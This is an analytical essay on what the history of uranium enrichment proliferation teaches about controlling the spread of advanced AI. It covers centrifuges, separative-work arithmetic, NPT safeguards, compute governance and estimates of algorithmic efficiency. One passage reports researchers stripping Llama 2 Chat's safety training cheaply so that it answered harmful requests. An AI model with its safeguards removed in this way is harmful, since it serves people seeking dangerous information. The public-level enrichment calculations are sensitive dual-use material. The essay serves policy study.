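# What the spread of uranium enrichment technology teaches about controlling the spread of advanced AI

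## Uranium enrichment, AI training and why they are compared

Uranium enrichment is the industrial process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if carried further, into the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. In the first decades of the nuclear age, only a few states could afford it. Then the gas centrifuge, which was much smaller and more economical than earlier enrichment equipment, spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Training is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training the most advanced models also takes money and equipment that few organisations have, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. People who work on AI policy study the nuclear record because of these similarities. Governments have tried for more than half a century to stop the spread of enrichment technology,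 which is both useful and dangerous, and enough of that history is now public to judge how well they did.

### Uranium-235, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that are chemically alike but differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, and 0.72% is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2023), the world's nuclear inspectorate. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment (US Office of Nuclear Energy, *Uranium Enrichment, Explained*, 2025). Commercial reactors run on low-enriched uranium with 3–5% uranium-235 (The Conversation, *Nuclear weapons and Iran's uranium enrichment program*). Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Countries with nuclear weapons tend to use about 90%, which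 The Independent and most other writers call weapons-grade.

Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done at low levels of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 138 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel at 4% contains 24, uranium at 20% contains only 4, and weapons-grade uranium contains roughly one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed more than four fifths of the unwanted atoms, and going from 4% to 90% takes much less work than the gap between those percentages suggests. Iran's stock of uranium at 60% worries governments for the same reason. The Independent notes that going from 60% to 90% is easier than reaching 60% in the first place. Specialists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of material with the degree of enrichment.

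A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier isotope gathers towards the wall, so the machine can produce one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. A single machine yields too little enrichment and too little material to be of practical use. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how many machines are linked into a cascade, one after another to raise the level of enrichment and side by side to raise the quantity.

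A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, because it repeats one small enrichment step that works on reactor-grade uranium just as it does on natural uranium. Wood and colleagues estimate that a fuel plant could begin converting its own product into weapons material within days. They add that a plant big enough to supply a single commercial reactor could make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. Governments therefore focus on *breakout time*, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

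Owning such a plant also doesn't prove anything about a state's intent. A state with reactors can usually buy enrichment abroad for less. But Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enrichment at a national plant cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power. A government can defend that as a modest premium for a secure supply.

### The treaty bargain and safeguards

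Governments manage this overlap through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is a bargain that gives two groups of states different duties. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire weapons. In return, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in exchanges of equipment and knowledge for it. No article forbids a party to enrich uranium. The states without weapons also accept safeguards, which are declarations, accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear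 material to weapons. IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains that a country declares the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material, and the agency then verifies the declaration independently. Exporters may supply equipment specially designed for enrichment to a state without weapons only if safeguards cover the material that passes through the equipment. A list of such equipment is called a *trigger list* because exporting an item on it triggers this requirement.

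Wood and colleagues describe the premise of safeguards as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors do not physically stop a violation, but they aim to find it early enough for other governments to act. There is little time for this if a plant can switch purpose in days, and none if the plant was never declared. The danger of undeclared plants led the IAEA's board to approve a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. It gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places and, according to Liou's IAEA explainer *Legally bound*, the right to take environmental samples at specific locations. States choose whether to sign it. IAEA figures show that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, covering all their nuclear material, and that 137 of those states also had the protocol in force. The agency was able to conclude that all nuclear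 material remained in peaceful activities for 75 of the 137.

The arrangement is under strain. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but had still not let the agency inspect it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also not returned to any of the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The treaty's latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, partly because of disagreement over Iran, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Even so, 191 states remain parties to the treaty.

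### Training a model and running it

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *model weights*. During training, a computer passes huge amounts of data through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers do this on thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. They count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and call the total for one model its *training compute*.

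OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, according to the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that renting enough chips for a run of that size would have cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices.

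Training an AI model requires data and algorithms as well as compute. Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to turn data and compute into a working model. *Algorithmic efficiency* rises each year, which means developers can reach the same performance with less computation. Together with better chips, this makes it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance.

Each answer from a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The total is large when a company serves millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues report that most AI computing already went into running models when they wrote. But someone who wants only a few copies for private use needs far less hardware than the developer needed for training. Sastry and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could already run on a phone, though slowly.

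Who holds the weights therefore matters, because anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these are called *open-weight models*. After Meta released the weights of Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed its safety training with $200 and a single graphics chip, and the altered model complied with most requests for harmful information. Thieves could obtain unpublished weights by breaking into a developer's systems. Another method, *distillation*, doesn't require the weights. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and the weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability at lower cost.

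### The comparison as Sastry and colleagues drew it

People compared AI to nuclear technology before 2024, but the step-by-step comparison of AI training with uranium enrichment comes from a short appendix to a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. The nineteen co-authors come from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and they state that they do not all endorse every claim in the paper. They call the analogy suggestive and imperfect, and it is best read as a first sketch.

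| | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the input | Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | Factories turn raw materials into chips |
| The costly step | Enrichment | Training |
| The result | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

Enriching uranium and training advanced AI are both slow and expensive, and both produce something with harmless and harmful uses. Inspectors could in principle monitor either one. The paper presents these similarities as encouraging. States have tracked uranium from the mine onwards with serial numbers, export controls, remote monitoring and inspections, and the paper gives that system some of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. It suggests that governments might track advanced chips in a similar way, from the factory to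 the data centre. It says this should be easier in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods (items with both ordinary and weapons-related uses) on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The paper concedes in an appendix footnote that the material processed in training is data, and that chips do the processing. A chip then corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This affects which lessons apply to AI. If chips are like uranium, the method to borrow is material accounting, in which inspectors track every kilogram through the system. If chips are like centrifuges, the relevant experience is the attempt to stop the spread of the machines and the skill of building them, which was much less successful. The centrifuge comparison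 seems sounder because the owner of a chip, like the owner of a centrifuge, can use it repeatedly and switch from a permitted purpose to a forbidden one.

The authors also note other limits to the comparison. Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has very many, so having a model reveals less about what its owner intends. Uranium's radioactivity helps customs officers at borders and inspectors in plants detect it, but chips give off no such signal. The nuclear rules developed over decades, through hard political fights and in response to crises, into what the authors describe as a patchwork, so they are not an example of acting in advance.

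Sastry and colleagues are most troubled that model weights, once downloaded, can be used by someone with moderate expertise, and they find no obvious nuclear parallel. Published information about nuclear weapons has seldom been enough to build one, partly because the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and not from documents. A would-be proliferator who has read everything still has to produce the HEU. Someone who downloads a model's weights has no equivalent task left, because the weights are the product of the costly step. Copying a model also takes only the time to transfer a file, while each additional bomb's worth of uranium takes as much enrichment as the first.

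### When the costly step becomes cheap

Proposals modelled on the nuclear system depend on training being expensive. Belfield, for instance, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a treaty under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would have the same role in this treaty as access to nuclear technology has in the NPT. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites.

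Sastry and colleagues expect cheaper chips and better methods to weaken many compute controls over time. They still defend such controls because the leading developers should stay few and visible. Matching a past model such as GPT-4 takes less and less compute, but building the most capable model of the day takes more and more, provided that larger training runs keep producing better models. If what matters is having the best model, control over the largest training runs may hold for a long time. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to do grave harm, the leaders' advantage stops mattering once many others have reached that level. Some harmful abilities may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, surpassed people at predicting protein shapes with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

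The danger from uranium depends on reaching a fixed level, because a bomb's worth of HEU can destroy a city whether or not a richer state has a better bomb. The centrifuge made that amount attainable for countries that could never have paid for the older plants. Enrichment is therefore a hard test for any *supply-side control*, a measure that limits access to a technology without reducing the desire for it. For AI, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such controls may only delay the spread of a capability, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare. The important measure is then the *capability lag*, the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a given follower reaching it.

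The history of uranium enrichment shows how well controls on an expensive physical step held up once that step became cheaper. It shows how long each measure delayed the spread of enrichment after the centrifuge lowered the price, and how it did so. For AI, the question is whether the same methods are available when the machine is a chip and the product is a file.

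## Measuring how much easier enrichment became

The height of a technical barrier is the least effort needed to overcome it. For enrichment, that is the effort of building the smallest plant that can produce enough HEU for a bomb in about a year. Building one takes money, people and time, and carries some risk of detection. Fuel companies compete on the cost of each SWU, but a government that wants only a few weapons cares more about how hard it is to build such a plant.

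US officials noticed this difference early. In 1960 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, expected centrifuges eventually to produce uranium-235 at about the price the commission already charged, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Even without a large saving per unit, centrifuges alarmed the commission because a small plant could now enrich uranium and would be easy to hide.

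### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

The older method, gaseous diffusion, forces uranium gas through a porous membrane, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. K-25, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a mile long and had 3,000 stages. It cost $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Diffusion plants had to be huge because each stage enriched the uranium so little. A stage's separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. Wood and colleagues give a factor of at most 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. This difference compounds over successive stages. The ratio in weapons-grade uranium is about 1,240 times the ratio in natural uranium, an increase that takes nearly 1,800 multiplications by 1.004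 but only about 40 by 1.2. Real plants need more stages than this simple calculation suggests, but diffusion still takes thousands and centrifuges dozens.

This set the minimum cost of enriching uranium. A state could not save money by building only the first few dozen stages of a diffusion plant, because the uranium would come out barely enriched. It had to pay for almost the whole chain before it got anything useful. A centrifuge chain is much shorter, so even a complete one can be small.

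Power use fell just as sharply. A diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A typical centrifuge plant draws about 160, which Wood and colleagues compare to a food-preparation building. Infrared cameras cannot distinguish a centrifuge plant from its surroundings. The plant also leaks so little gas that air sampling cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away, so inspectors would need to know roughly where to look. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it some 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it.

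Sources disagree about how much the smallest enrichment plant would cost. The MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, one of Wood's co-authors, writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit into a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million (quoted in Milan, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025). By comparison, Oak Ridge's diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The physicist James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more, even for a state that starts from stolen designs.

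Part of the gap arises because Acton includes the cost of developing the technology, while Kemp prices a finished plant. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection from the US Army War College, Kemp puts the machines alone at under $10 million. He bases this on the inflation-adjusted price at which a German firm offered an early centrifuge around 1960, and he assumes that the price covered the firm's costs. He adds that the building, piping and controls might cost more than the machines. This is weak evidence for a precise figure, and $20 million looks like a minimum. But even Acton's estimate is a small fraction of what K-25 cost.

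### The arithmetic of separative work

The number of SWU in a task follows from a *value function*, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so it measures how far a batch of uranium is from being thoroughly mixed. The separative work in a task is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

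Work = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms of the product, the depleted leftover (called *tails*) and the feed.

Kemp estimates that a first weapon would need roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. To produce that from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, a plant must take in 5,339 kg and discard 5,314 kg. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.856 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two, gives about 4,800 SWU.

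Now suppose the operator pauses at 4%, the level of reactor fuel. The intermediate stock is about 680 kg, and making it takes some 3,550 SWU, or about three quarters of the total. At 20%, the plant has done more than nine tenths of the work. (These shares assume that the later steps deplete their leftovers only to the natural level and return them to the start. An operator who strips them all the way to 0.3% has done about two thirds of the work at 4%.)

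A plant that would need a year to make this material from natural uranium would therefore need about three months if it began with a stock of reactor fuel. A state can build up that stock openly, under safeguards, for a civilian purpose, and so shorten the time without adding centrifuges. An estimate of breakout time based only on the number of centrifuges will be badly wrong, because the size and enrichment level of the stockpile matter as much.

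### What American forecasters expected

SWU arithmetic measures the size of the task but doesn't show which countries can manage it. The AEC asked a contractor, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, to study that. Its analysts sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how long each would need to produce HEU for weapons with centrifuges. They reported in 1960 and again in 1964.

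| Class of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry (Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

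The differences between the classes are surprisingly small. In 1960 the analysts estimated that a country with hardly any industry would need only three years longer than West Germany, if it had help. They also concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, although a country in the lowest class would struggle to keep it completely hidden.

The largest uncertainty in 1960 was whether centrifuges could be made to work together in a cascade. The analysts had seen no sign that anyone had connected and run even two. The AEC therefore paid Union Carbide to try, partly to learn how easily other countries might do the same. According to the National Security Archive's account of Kemp's research, a team of at most 15 people learned to make the machines and had a cascade running within 15 months.

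The 1964 estimates were longer than the time the team took, even though they were made after its success. One reason to take both results seriously is that they cover different tasks. The team only had to show that a cascade worked, while the forecasts covered building a secret plant with enough output for a weapon. The team also had a head start because it worked from a Soviet design that the engineer Gernot Zippe had reproduced in Virginia. The design was described in reports that the US government had released to the public by 1960. Such a head start was worth two to three years, according to the 1964 study.

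Pakistan offers a rough check on these numbers. The 1964 study placed it in the lowest class, with a forecast of nine years. A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in 1975, and Kemp cites an estimate that by about 1983 Pakistan could make enough HEU for one bomb every two years. That took about eight years, with stolen designs and foreign equipment, which is close to the forecast, although a single case proves little.

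In 1960 an AEC official also told the State Department that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. More than half a century later, Acton counted 14 states operating enrichment plants, fewer than the official said already had the skills in 1960.

### Kemp's comparison of national programmes

Forecasts can be wrong, so Kemp studied the histories of centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp's chapter reports that 17 of the 20 began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and that 14, without foreign assistance, brought their centrifuges to a level suitable for making weapons.

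Unaided programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The British team, like the American one, never had more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Its engineers had only modest educations and knew essentially nothing about centrifuges when they began. Australia had the slowest unaided programme on record, which took almost six years to go from nothing to a working cascade. It was also the smallest, starting with three people and never exceeding six.

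These times cover development, not building a full plant. Kemp expects building the plant to take more people but less skill, and notes that the British hired untrained workers to make parts for their first pilot plant. He thinks an engineering firm with a few dozen employees could manage the whole project, though a loosely organised terrorist group probably couldn't.

Accounts of the study give slightly different counts, but the differences don't affect its argument. MIT News and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) mention 21 programmes, while Kemp's own texts give 20 countries. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 unaided successes rather than 14.

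A more serious problem is that Kemp concludes basic centrifuges are probably within the technical capability of nearly any country, which the sample doesn't show directly. Most of the countries that managed without help were already industrial, among them France, Japan, Sweden and Italy. Kemp's conclusion is a reasonable inference from how few people and how little equipment they needed. The sample also consists of countries that acquired centrifuges. It leaves out any that tried and failed, or gave up before anyone noticed, and including them would make the average development time longer. Even among the 20 listed, Libya's programme never succeeded, as Kemp says in an endnote.

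The phrase "without foreign assistance" also needs qualifying. The programmes that began after 1960 had no foreign engineers or suppliers, but almost all of them started from the published Zippe reports.

The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that the countries that have worried governments most, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit and questionable purchases abroad. Kemp accepts that they bought abroad but denies that they had to. He thinks Pakistan probably lost time by copying an advanced stolen design when a simpler machine would have served, and that both Pakistan and Iran would almost certainly have succeeded on their own. Comparing past programmes cannot settle what would have happened without the purchases, but it does show that a small, competent team in a functioning industrial state could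 develop a centrifuge in one to three years with the tools of the 1960s and 1970s.

Those tools matter because the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since. Nextgov quotes Kemp as saying that the technology stood still while the abilities of states grew. The barrier to enrichment dropped abruptly when the centrifuge replaced diffusion, then kept falling for decades as machine tools, computers and engineering education spread. Kemp told MIT News that the barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Export controls on nuclear equipment could not have stopped this later decline, because those tools and skills spread for reasons unrelated to uranium.

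### Organisation as the barrier that remains

Few countries have the bomb, even though enrichment became much easier. Many never wanted it, and Kemp's own policy advice focuses on whether countries want it. But some governments wanted it badly and still failed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that the successful ones generally took far longer than expected, even as hardware and knowledge spread. He blames rulers in developing countries who undermine the professionalism of their own scientists and technicians.

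In Hymans's account, Argentina's Juan Perón alienated the country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to possess nuclear secrets. Tito's nuclear programme in Yugoslavia was poorly organised and lost talent to the West, and when he ordered his generals to match India's 1974 test, they did not. Mao wanted the bomb just as much, but his manager Nie Rongzhen was free to let the specialists work, and China tested a device after about half a decade. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) accepts that these stories show the value of good management, and notes that Hymans is attempting something far more ambitious, a general theory of why some weapons projects are efficient and others are not.

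Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, also finds organisational failure, but whereas Hymans faults rulers for meddling, she describes rulers who could not have directed the work even if they had tried. In War on the Rocks she writes that both rulers knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what their scientists chose to tell them. They mostly left the scientists to run the programmes, and the scientists did not always know what they were supposed to do. The Iraqis joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Libya fared worse than Iraq because Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's state institutions in the 1970s. Together, the two accounts suggest that a weapons project needs a state that can set a goal, check progress and otherwise leave the engineers alone.

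Kemp partly grants the point. He told MIT News that states still have to know how to run a research and development programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose institutions held them back. He expects such weaknesses to stop only a small subset of future proliferators. Hymans's figure of one half can be consistent with this because he counts attempts at a weapon, by any route and including those that collapsed early, while Kemp counts countries that acquired centrifuges, many of which never tried to build a bomb. A country may be able to make a centrifuge but still lack the institutions to sustain a weapons project for a decade.

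The centrifuge probably lowered the organisational barrier too, though by less than it lowered the technical one. Fifteen engineers are easier to recruit, pay and protect from politics than the 12,000 people who worked at Oak Ridge's diffusion plant. Kemp concedes that controls on technology can make a badly run programme's troubles worse, so they are most effective against the states least able to work around them. Relying on incompetence is an uncomfortable policy, because no outside government can keep another state badly run, and that state's next ruler may appoint an able manager like Nie Rongzhen.

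### Whether lasers could lower the barrier again

Laser enrichment uses finely tuned light to act on only one isotope. If it worked cheaply on a small scale, it might replace the centrifuge, as the centrifuge replaced diffusion. GE Hitachi advertised that a plant using Silex, an Australian laser process, would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton points out that these qualities might also make a secret plant harder to find.

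Laser enrichment was disappointing for a long time. The United States Enrichment Corporation ended the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. It also abandoned Silex in 2003, judging it too expensive to commercialise. General Electric bought the rights to Silex in 2006, and US regulators licensed a commercial plant in September 2012. When Acton wrote, more than three years later, GE Hitachi had still not decided whether to build it. His history ends there, a decade before 2026, so it cannot show whether lasers are making enrichment easier today.

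Twenty-seven years of failure by a rich state suggest that no small team was about to build a laser enrichment plant, but they don't show that laser enrichment will stay that hard. The Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge during the Second World War because the machines kept breaking down, yet less than twenty years later Union Carbide's team of 15 had a cascade running. Once someone had solved the hard problem and others knew the solution, following became much easier. A commercial success with lasers could have the same effect, even if the owner kept every detail secret, because other states would at least know that lasers were worth the effort.

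Nobody in the US government tried to estimate this risk before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence. The Commission held that its only duty on proliferation was to check how GE Hitachi handled classified information, and that the rest was a matter for the executive branch, which ignored it. GE Hitachi itself made the only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of the people who wrote it.

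## Measuring how fast AI training is getting cheaper

Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes as many SWU today as it did in 1945, although the centrifuge has made each SWU easier to supply. Cheaper chips likewise make each FLOP of AI training easier to supply, but better methods also reduce the number of FLOP that a given ability requires. This makes the barrier to training harder to measure than the barrier to enrichment.

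### Chips, methods and borrowed ability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Hardware (H) turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithms (A) turn FLOP into performance:

performance = A(H(dollars))

The number of FLOP that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms for image recognition halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Together, these gains should cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. In practice, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or 3.8-fold a year.

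The formula leaves out distillation, which lets a developer reuse what a stronger model has learned. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Analysts usually count only the compute that went into the smaller model, so the saving looks like a better algorithm. Distillation mostly helps developers match existing models with less compute, and does much less for those trying to surpass them.

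### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from released models. One method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Another is to fit a statistical model that divides progress between extra compute and everything else.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods, and its statistical results for Meta's LLaMA models show how the second works. The first step is to estimate k, the amount by which ability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute. The next is to estimate Δb, the yearly rise in ability that compute doesn't explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

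gain = e^(Δb/k)

For the first LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a gain of about 5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10. For LLaMA 2, the gain is about 4 times a year, with an interval of 1 (no progress) to 10. Small errors in k change the estimated gain a lot because k is in the exponent.

Until recently, the usual estimate was that the compute required for training halved every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. It came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it beside two similar later figures: a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is only partly reassuring, because *The Price of Progress* measures the price of running models, not the compute needed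 to train them. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

Newer estimates of training efficiency are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits a separate line for each level of ability. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× per year, but the median is 16× and Scher's overall guess is 20×. The same year, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model and estimated 3× per year. Epoch AI's review compares these results and gives its own best guess.

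| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The ranges are this wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Trends drawn from a handful of models can also be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for twelve months, it would shrink by a factor of more than 200 million. One of the statistical models was based on a different weak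 point, the assumption that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Comparing just two models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, gives a rough check. A Chinese company released DeepSeek-V3 21 months after GPT-4, and in Epoch AI's data it scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year, and the true figure should be higher because DeepSeek-V3 did more than match GPT-4. A rate of 3 times a year therefore looks cautious, though some of the gain may have come from reuse.

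Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest recent figure, a factor of about 1.6 a year with the data and model size held fixed. That condition explains much of the difference from higher estimates, because Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, which Gundlach's figure excludes. Someone trying to reproduce an existing capability can also use better data, so the higher estimates are closer to what they would experience.

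### Gains that appear only at large scale

Epoch AI's reviewer finds a rate of 10 times a year slightly suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies a millionfold gain between two models whose designs are not very different. Part of that gain may come from better data, and part from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), again with Gundlach as first author, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with a modern version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. The switch to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account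 for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller inventions tested add up to a gain of less than tenfold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how comparing each year's models with the same old design can mislead an analyst. The newer design's advantage grows every year because developers use it on larger and larger training runs, but the analyst mistakes this growth for a steady supply of new inventions. If compute had stopped growing, much of the progress would have stopped too.

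If this is right, developers with the most compute have gained the most from better algorithms, and smaller ones have gained less than the headline rates suggest. But the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test the idea and assumes that gains are the same at every scale. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

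Even if efficiency gains do depend on scale, that leaves behind university groups and hobbyists but does little to slow a well-funded follower. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly a hundred times the scale at which the extrapolated gain already exceeds 20,000-fold.

### A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years. If g is 3, the requirement falls to 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and to less than 4 × 10²⁴ after three. The table repeats the calculation with Gundlach's rate of 1.6 and Epoch AI's rate of 10. The last column shows how the dollar cost falls if the price of a FLOP also keeps halving every two years. It starts from $100 million, which is the minimum rental cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at early 2024 prices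 according to Sastry and colleagues.

| Gain per year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | $8.6 million |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.3 million |
| 10× | 1 year | 10²³ | $35,000 |

After three years, training would cost $8.6 million at the slowest rate, which a company could pay, and $35,000 at the fastest, which many individuals could pay. The costs differ by a factor of more than 200, so who the followers will be depends on which rate is right. The rate matters less for a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would soon stop covering this capability at any of the three rates.

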